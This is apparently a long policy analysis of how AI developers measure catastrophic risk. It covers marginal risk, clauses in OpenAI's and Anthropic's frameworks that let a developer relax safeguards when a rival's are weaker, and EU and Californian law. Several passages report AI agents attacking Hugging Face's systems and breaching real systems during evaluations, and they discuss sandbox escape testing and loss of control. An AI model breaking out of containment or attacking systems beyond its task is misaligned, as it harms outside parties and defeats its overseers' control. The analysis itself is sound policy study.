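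OpenAI's criteria can exclude a harm with a much higher expected cost than one they include. Suppose fraud costs the world $500 billion a year, and a new model raises this by 2%, or $10 billion. The invented model from the earlier sections adds 10 expected deaths per year from attacks that would each kill 10,000 people. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected cost of the added attacks is $100 million a year, one hundredth that of the added fraud. OpenAI's criteria would include the attacks but probably exclude the fraud, because it isn't new and $10 billion a year isn't severe enough.

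Many people would still want the developer to concentrate on the attack, because a society can absorb slightly more fraud every year but may not recover easily from 10,000 sudden deaths. That is a defensible way to weigh disasters, but when a developer uses a list of criteria to decide in advance, nobody has to compare the two figures.

Slow harms drop out partly because they are hard to measure. The largest laboratory trial of uplift so far lasted eight weeks, which is too short to detect a loss of skill among doctors that takes five years. Waiting five years would not solve the problem either, because by then there might be too few doctors working without AI to form a control group. If the developer compares each model with the one before it, a slow decline also becomes part of the baseline through risk creep.

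Meta at least names a danger of this type. It says people might gradually become unable to understand or override AI decisions as they come to depend on AI for supervision and lose the skill to do it themselves. But Meta lists this as an emerging risk, and it has not yet set thresholds for emerging risks because it considers the available tests too immature.

Harms that grow with the number of users are hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose a model has 500 million users and its medical advice is sometimes wrong, so that each year 1 in 100,000 of them dies after following it. That is

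500,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 5,000 deaths per year.

If researchers gave the model to 100 people for a year, they would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a death from bad medical advice. No single incident would come close to the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Total deaths would be in the thousands, which might meet the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm, but that framework also requires a risk to be net new, and bad medical advice is not.

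New kinds of harm, such as loss of control, are easier to count as marginal risks because their baseline is zero. Developers also seem more willing to relax their other requirements for such harms. When Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026, for example, it did not try to list the catastrophes that might result. It looks instead for failures in what keeps AI under control now, such as the ability to test a model properly before release and monitor it afterwards. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if AI systems stopped performing as intended.

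This assumption is reasonable for a danger with no history. But one could make a similar assumption about manipulation, for example that something terrible would eventually happen if a few companies' models could reliably change what most voters believe. Developers probably treat the two risks differently partly because loss of control is plainly about AI, while manipulation looks like an old problem that AI makes worse.

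### When absolute risk blames a model for too much

Developers should still consider the baseline rather than count every harm that involves their models. In the medical advice example, 5,000 people die each year after following the model's advice. Suppose that without the model, the same users would have relied on worse advice from websites and friends, and 6,000 of them would have died.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Deaths per year from wrong medical advice |
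|---|---|
| Without the model | 6,000 |
| With the model | 5,000 |
| Change | −1,000 |

A developer that looked only at absolute risk would count 5,000 deaths and might withhold the model, in which case a thousand more people would die each year. The marginal risk is negative, and in this case it is the better guide to the decision. The developer should still try to correct the wrong advice, because it may be able to prevent some of the 5,000 deaths.

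Counting incidents leads to the same error. Most fraudsters now use email, and before long most may use AI to write their messages. The number of frauds involving AI would then approach the total number of frauds, even if that total had not changed. Someone who saw only the count of frauds involving AI would think that AI had caused an increase in fraud.

Neither error means developers must choose one measure over the other. They could keep every serious harm on the list, new or not, and use the baseline only to estimate how much the model changes each one. Fraud and medical advice would then stay on the list, and the developer would report an increase, a decrease or a lack of evidence for each. This would take more work than assessing a short list of catastrophes, and many of the estimates would be poor.

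### The reply that other policies cover the rest

A developer's other safety work may still cover the harms that its framework excludes. Meta writes that catastrophic harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly repair, "remain serious", and that other safety processes deal with them. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many harms below the level of severity in the *Preparedness Framework*. For persuasion, it cites its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

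The reply has some merit, because a company needs different staff and methods to stop fraud than to stop a pandemic, and a framework that covered every harm might handle none of them well. OpenAI has also acted on harm far below its definition of severe. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked another company's systems during a test, it stopped some of its research work. It later paused part of its training for two weeks, partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level.

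A harm loses specific protections when OpenAI drops it from its framework. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI tests each relevant model before release, commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficient safeguards, and publishes the results. A rule against political manipulation limits what users may do, but it provides no measure of how persuasive the next model is and no threshold at which OpenAI would hold it back.

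Rules and monitoring also work only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, four months after it dropped persuasion from its framework. Its worst-case tests covered biology and hacking, but the framework no longer required one for persuasion, and OpenAI cannot monitor what people do with downloaded copies.

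## Does a rival's weaker safety justify weakening one's own?

A developer's safeguards can stop people from misusing its own model, but not from using a rival's instead. Several developers have therefore reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

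### The clauses

OpenAI's April 2025 clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with a "High" or "Critical" capability and protects it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the protections it requires for its own models in that area of risk, on three conditions.

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
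- It acknowledges publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause allows such a release, but OpenAI would need better safeguards than the rival's.

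Another passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other developers' models, including any public evidence of how well those developers protect them. A careless rival can therefore influence the decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause, and OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it does.

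Anthropic's exception was very narrow at first. In 2023, the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards because it would add only a little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

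GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its current protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but its commitments to delay more capable models now depend on the competition.

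| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
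| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Close competitors have weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

"Highly capable" here means the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last row is not in Anthropic's table but follows from what the table leaves out.

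The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. This is slightly too strong. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, but clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

The new policy also requires more openness about the reasoning than the old one did. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole imposes a high absolute risk, and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,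 must both approve the decision.

Google DeepMind had no such provision in its first framework, from 2024. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security against theft of a model's weights. DeepMind may lower this security if the model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than a general exception, because a thief gains little by stealing a model similar to those anyone can download. The EU's Code of Practice also appears to allow comparisons with open models for security.

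### The argument for matching a weaker rival

The reasoning behind these clauses goes roughly as follows.

1. A rival has released a model that can do the same dangerous things as the developer's own model and has weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to do harm will use the rival's model if the developer's model refuses to help them.
3. Strict safeguards on the developer's model therefore do little to reduce the total risk.
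4. These safeguards cost time, money and customers, and might cost the developer its place at the frontier.
5. The developer may therefore relax them.

Williams and colleagues noted in 2025 that no framework openly mentioned the competitive disadvantage in the fourth step. Anthropic now does, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

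This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against an ordinary safeguard. A company that stops developing models for a year may never catch up, but it would lose few customers by blocking dangerous virology questions. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation.

Companies in other industries rarely argue that a rival's weaker safety justifies weakening their own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while frontier developers mostly are not.

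### What the developer has to find out

Williams and colleagues say the developer has to establish, in three steps, that the other model has passed a capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Developers struggle with the first step even for their own models. Anthropic, for example, was still unsure about Claude Opus 4 when it released the model. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test scores, which can come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do.

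A rival's safeguards may be even harder to judge. Companies keep some of them secret, and a developer cannot work out everything a rival did before release from its model's answers. Two companies can also achieve equally good protection with different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge someone else's reliably.

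A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to make these mistakes in one direction. Overestimating a rival's abilities or underestimating the rival's safeguards would let it justify spending less on safety, while the opposite mistakes would oblige it to keep spending. Developers could reduce the problem by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. They can also test open-weight models directly.

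### Will attackers switch to the other model?

Even a developer that knows everything about its rival's model has to predict what attackers will do. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse stays the same only if at least three things are true.

- Attackers know that the rival's model can help them. Some may not, and may use a better-known model instead.
- They can switch to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but an open-weight model can be difficult to set up and run.
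- They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because one model may be good at something that the other does badly.

In the invented example from the earlier sections, 20 people a year try to grow a virus. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and one in ten of those who succeed releases it. Help from a model without effective safeguards raises the chance of growing the virus to 1 in 400. The rival's model is already available without effective safeguards, and the developer is considering weakening its own to the same level.

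| Attackers' behaviour (all figures invented) | Yearly chance of an attack before the change | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 would use the rival's model | 0.50% | 0.50% | None |
| 8 of the 20 use only the developer's model | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.12 points |
| The same, but with both models together each attacker has a 1 in 300 chance | 0.38% | 0.67% | 0.29 points |

The argument for matching the rival holds fully in the first row. In the second, the developer's safeguards were protecting the public from eight people who would not have gone elsewhere. In the third, the increase exceeds the 0.25-percentage-point limit used earlier. Each model has the same abilities and safeguards in the first row as in the second, so a developer could test both models thoroughly and still not know which of those rows applied.

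### Accidents and loss of control

Unlike attackers, people who are harmed by accident do not look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidental harms, such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, to increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

Suppose a rival's model has 100 million users, and its bad health advice kills 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 1,000 people. The developer's own model has 400 million users and better safeguards, which reduce the rate to 1 in a million, or 400 deaths a year. If the developer relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, deaths among its own users rise to 4,000 a year. The deaths from the rival's model don't offset this increase, so the annual total rises by 3,600, from 1,400 to 5,000.

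The risk of losing control of an AI system also tends to add up. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

If ten models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 9.6%. If the models shared a flaw that made them escape in exactly the same circumstances, adding a second model would leave the chance of an escape at 1%. But Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, in which case two escapes could be more than twice as bad as one.

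OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer could use the model, which shows that a model can cause harm without an attacker choosing it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's failures did not make OpenAI's any less harmful to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had weakened its containment because Anthropic's was also poor, it would have made another break-in more likely.

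OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. These measures protect outsiders from OpenAI's own models, so their value does not depend on what a rival does.

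### Three developers and an 89% chance of disaster

Some critics think that marginal risk cannot justify a developer's recklessness even in theory. There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on who is counting, so each should be responsible for at least a tenth of the total risk. If the total is a high chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much.

A reply to this argument extends the earlier example of three developers with independent chances of 80% each. The 80% is now the chance that a developer builds an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each developer has only a 10% chance of making its system safe. Whichever system comes first decides the outcome, because a safe one would stop the others from doing harm. With three developers, the chance of disaster is

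(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%.

With two, it is

(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%.

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, not a third. The critics' estimate is therefore wrong when the risk is very high, because the other two developers would probably cause the disaster anyway. But this hardly excuses the third developer, since the three together would almost certainly kill everyone.

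The small figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Two developers | Three developers | Effect of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the reply | 86.4% | 89.28% | +2.88 points |
| A safe system does not stop dangerous ones | 92.16% | 97.80% | +5.64 points |
| The third developer makes everyone hurry, which halves each one's chance of safety | 86.4% | 94.24% | +7.84 points |
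| The third developer has a 50% chance of making its system safe | 86.4% | 76.05% | −10.35 points |

The last row is close to how a safety-minded company might justify its existence. If a careful developer is as likely as the others to be first, its participation makes the world safer. But if it relaxes its safety work to match the other two, the chance of disaster rises by more than 13 points, from 76.05% to 89.28%. A developer that compared itself with its rivals and saw only the 2.88 points would badly underestimate the safety it was giving up.

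The relaxed developer can argue that care takes time. Suppose the careful company is so slow that its system matters only if both of the others fail. The chance of disaster is then 88%, and its caution has reduced the risk by only 1.28 points. This is presumably the thinking behind Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises the comment. The disagreement is largely about how much each safeguard slows a developer, which probably differs between a filter and a year's pause.

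All these calculations also treat the number of developers and their behaviour as fixed. They leave out the possibility that the three developers agree to stop, which would reduce the risk to zero in this example. Critics of marginal risk consider this its worst fault, because a company that reasons only about its own small contribution may never seek such an agreement.

### How matching can turn into a race

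If every developer may relax its safeguards to match the least careful one, a single careless company can lower the standard for the whole industry. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". They also describe a slower version, in which many companies each weaken their safeguards by a small and seemingly reasonable amount, much like the risk creep that comes from repeated releases.

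OpenAI's third condition offers some protection because the company must remain safer than the rival it is responding to. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a comparable model that blocks 50%. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could lower its rate to 51% but not to 50%, and it would have to raise the rate again if the rival improved. This is better than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which set no such minimum, but it would still let OpenAI block far fewer dangerous requests than before.

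The condition that OpenAI publicly acknowledge weakening its safeguards helps outsiders hold it to account. But other developers also learn of the change, and any with a similar clause could use it as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

Anthropic is trying to avoid such a race by rewarding good behaviour. It currently commits to being strict if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are strict too. This makes sense if developers would rather all be careful than all be reckless, and mainly need assurance that the others will stay careful.

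However, the commitment is fragile because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. A single secretive company would release Anthropic from it, even if the others were exemplary. If there were five competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five would is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

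A company that changes its promises may also lose trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes the view that Anthropic was right to abandon its old commitment but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its word. Even if a commitment to pause was a mistake, rivals have less reason to rely on the company's next commitment if the company can drop it when it becomes burdensome.

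### Who is responsible when either model would have been enough?

When an attacker could use either of two equally dangerous models, it is also hard to say which company is to blame for the attack. The company whose model the attacker used can say that the attack would have happened anyway with its rival's model. If this excuses the company, it would also have excused the rival, so neither company is responsible for an attack that their safeguards would not have stopped.

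The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses this kind of problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether the victim dies, given what the other does. Parfit argues that both still act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

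Parfit's reasoning fits two developers that release dangerous models at about the same time. It applies less clearly to a developer that comes second, cannot influence the first and would save nobody by holding back. Parfit's gunmen are also trying to kill, whereas the developers only make killing easier for somebody else. Still, the second developer needs to be right that its restraint would save nobody, and it could easily be wrong because some attackers don't switch to the other model.

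Courts face a similar difficulty. They often use a "but for" test, under which they consider whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each mining company can truthfully argue that its own precautions would not have saved him. If exposure at one mine alone would not have made him ill, preventing his illness would have required precautions at four of the five mines. Some courts would nevertheless hold every company liable.

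In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the best-known British asbestos case, the House of Lords allowed victims of mesothelioma and their families to claim against employers who had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The difficulty there was missing evidence, whereas in the example of the five mines, the "but for" test excuses each company even if everyone knows exactly what happened.

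Neither example shows how a court would treat an AI developer, particularly when a criminal has deliberately misused the model. But a developer that relaxes existing safeguards may be in a worse legal position than one that never had them because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it could hardly call a danger unforeseeable after putting safeguards in place against it. Liability would also change the fourth step of the argument for matching a rival, because weaker safeguards would no longer simply save money.

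### Has any developer used its clause?

It is unclear whether any developer has lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge such a change publicly, but a rival's weak safeguards could influence OpenAI's routine assessments without any announcement. OpenAI is also revising its framework, so its clause may change.

OpenAI's recent conduct mostly suggests that it would delay its work rather than weaken its safety standards. In November 2026, it said that it had paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet those standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also defended his company's record by citing sacrifices such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively. These examples show that frontier developers can accept some competitive disadvantage for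 safety, but none involved a pause long enough to test Anthropic's argument about losing its place at the frontier.

Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, but it states in version 3.4 of its policy that this has not yet happened. If it had relied on marginal risk to go ahead, it would have to explain this in one of its regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. These claims concern the company's own models and methods, not its competitors'.

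Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors may soon matter more. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026 that its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research should count as reached. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it might be getting close. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", so Anthropic now has to judge whether it has a clear lead or whether all its close competitors are safe. If neither is true, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to pause.

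## Which definition does the law use?

The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as makers of medical devices do. California's law covers only certain kinds of disaster and excludes dangers from information that people can already get without AI. Neither law defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on a company's objectives. Developers cannot change these legal definitions themselves, though they can revise their own safety frameworks when competition makes them inconvenient.

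### Risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk in Article 3 as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The wording is almost the same as in ISO 14971.

The Act defines 68 terms, but "harm" is not one of them. The best guide is its definition of a "serious incident", which includes deaths, serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. This is broader than the idea of harm that makers of medical devices use. For example, software that rejects every prospective tenant with a foreign name affects those applicants' right to equal treatment, even though it injures nobody.

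The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, found that standards built on an organisation's objectives are unsuited to the Act. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while an assessment under ISO 31000 starts from the organisation's objectives. A bank could follow ISO 31000 and judge its loan-scoring software mainly by how much money the bank might lose. The assessment might then leave out the harm to an applicant whom the software rejected because of her ethnic background.

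### The European risk management standard

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are therefore drafting their own standard, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026). It uses the product-safety approach and defines risk by probability and severity. Its scope excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements.

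Under the draft standard prEN 18228, damage to property counts as harm only when it can affect somebody's health, safety or rights. If an AI system deleted a museum's photographs, that would be harm under ISO/IEC Guide 51 but perhaps not under prEN 18228, while deleting a hospital's patient records would be harm under both. As with medical devices, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify what level is acceptable.

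In late 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* lists 7 May as the start of the enquiry stage, when national members comment on the draft, and 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

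A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two bodies skip this vote if the enquiry goes well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version. If they skip the vote on prEN 18228, a sound objection from November may have no effect on the first edition.

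Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission has already cited a related standard on quality management, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a Spanish news report, dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. prEN 18228 supports duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. There is still some time to cite it, because those duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (Mondaq's *EU AI Act*).

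The presumption gives the people who write standards considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. Outsiders cannot easily follow their work, and the German edition of the draft costs at least €173.40. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

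### Do fundamental rights fit the definition?

The draft standard uses probability and severity to assess risks to fundamental rights as well as risks of injury. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2025) objects that these two quantities do not fully describe damage to rights.

Suppose a city uses software to select benefit claimants for fraud investigations. Out of 100,000 claimants, it wrongly selects 1,000, of whom 900 belong to one ethnic minority. The provider then improves the software, and it wrongly selects only 100 people, 90 of them from the minority. The probability of a mistake has fallen by 90%, which a safety engineer would count as a large reduction in risk. But 90% of the people wrongly selected still belong to the minority, and each of them has as strong a complaint as before. Whether the city has discriminated unlawfully depends on its reasons for treating people differently,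 which the error rate alone doesn't establish.

Severity is also hard to measure. If software reads a million people's private messages and nobody ever finds out, the probability of an interference with their privacy is 100%, but there is no injury to place on a scale from "minor" to "fatal".

The EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, which doesn't have to mean multiplying them. An assessor can consider the two separately and describe severity in words, including how important the affected right is and whether the damage can be undone. Courts also judge interferences with many rights by whether they are proportionate to a legitimate aim. For some uses, nobody has to estimate probability or severity, because the Act prohibits them outright. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes these uses as the highest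 of the law's four tiers.

prEN 18228 seems to be based on the view that rights need separate treatment, since it has a separate annex on them, including a part on criteria for acceptable interferences. That annex is informative too, so a provider does not have to follow it.

The reply shows that the definition can be applied to rights, but not that a company should be the one to apply it. A manufacturer can reasonably decide, within the law, how often a valve may jam, but it is harder to see why a software company should decide how much discrimination is acceptable, even if a court can later overrule the decision.

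### Systemic risk and the most advanced models

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act adds a second concept, systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model.

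The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a broad list of effects. It includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, as well as false or discriminatory content and damage to democratic processes. Political manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework, can therefore be a systemic risk in Europe. According to the recital, a developer's release strategy and the ease of removing a model's guardrails also affect the risk, which is particularly relevant to open-weight models.

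But the definition also includes a comparison. High-impact capabilities are those at least equal to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. Suppose the best models of 2026 can guide a novice through growing a virus. In 2029, a small company releases a model with the same ability, but by then the best models are far more capable. Under a literal reading of the definition, the small company's model does not have high-impact capabilities, so its risk is not systemic, even though the virus is just as deadly.

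A fixed threshold partly closes this gap. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), regardless of how capable other models are. The lead drafters of the EU's code for these models doubted that the threshold would stay appropriate. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, they said they wrote the safety rules for only about 5 to 15 providers, because the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

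Harms that grow with the number of users are hard to classify. In the earlier example, a model with 500 million users caused 5,000 deaths a year through bad medical advice. *Recital 111* indicates that a model can present systemic risk because of its reach alone. But Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a mediocre model can give bad medical advice too. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the provider could argue that these deaths fall outside the definition.

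### The Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet their duties on systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

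The Code does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Under its fourth commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, providers specify criteria for accepting a risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. The criteria are usually tiers. A provider must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, include at least one tier that its model has not reached, and justify why a model below a given tier is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, though they have to fix the tiers in advance.

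European law defines risk by probability and severity but lets developers keep using capability thresholds. Two providers can therefore comply with the Code while accepting very different probabilities of the same catastrophe.

### Similar models, open models and rivals

The Code allows a provider to do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already shown to comply. For example, the provider may skip the otherwise required independent external evaluation. To qualify, the new model must perform comparably on benchmarks and resemble the older model in other ways, such as architecture. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that want to follow the Code includes a section on such models.

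This could lead to risk creep if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last. The older model must itself have been shown to comply, which offers some protection because the provider cannot just compare a new model with one that nobody properly assessed.

The exemption is of little use for comparisons with competitors' models. According to the Code, the necessary information is typically available only for a provider's own models, and perhaps for open ones. A provider therefore can't skip its own tests on the grounds that a rival's chatbot seems equally willing to discuss viruses.

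For security, however, the Code requires providers to protect a model's weights against theft unless the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's clause on security uses the same logic. It is unclear how to apply the exemption to a model that is worse than an open one at most things but better at virology.

The Code has no equivalent exemption for safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't fully exclude comparisons with rivals. Providers write their own tiers, and the Code doesn't specify whether "uplift" in a tier means uplift over the tools of 2021 or over everything now on the market. The hypothetical model from the earlier sections adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack if the baseline is the tools of 2021, and 0.1 if it is today's market. A provider that chose today's market would still have to justify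 its criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which might reject them. Until the Office rules publicly on such a case, other developers will not know whether they can use the same argument.

### How OpenAI words its risks for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, has to comply with both European and Californian law. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both the systemic risks of the AI Act and the catastrophic risks of the Californian law.

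OpenAI's framework takes wording from both Recital 110 and California's law. Like Recital 110, it refers to lower barriers to entry for people who want to build weapons, and to the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses. The threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident comes from California, as does a phrase about conduct by an AI system that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California's threshold also includes serious injuries, whereas OpenAI mentions only "fatalities". This may make no difference, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm.

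The merged definition fits California's law better than the EU's. Discrimination against millions of job applicants could be a systemic risk under EU law, but it is not the kind of harm California's law covers, such as a single incident with 50 deaths. None of OpenAI's four categories clearly covers it either.

OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet for manipulation. However, its framework contains no actual probabilities. OpenAI says its tier system for cyberattacks "seeks to quantify" a model's abilities, but the published tiers are verbal descriptions, such as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". For biological and chemical weapons, a model is in the lowest tier if it offers only a minimal advantage over public information or search engines. It reaches the second tier if it gives novices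 meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, this document has no clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. It lists "market analyses" among its sources of information but doesn't explain how they affect the decision to release a model. OpenAI also commits to recording the conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. This is a good practice that few of the older frameworks include. For example, if the company accepted a risk on the assumption that a dangerous ability was rare, it would have to reconsider the decision when the ability became common.

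The Preparedness Framework still applies alongside the newer document and may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator who reads only that document could therefore miss the clause that matters most when competition is intense.

### California's catastrophic risk

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it.

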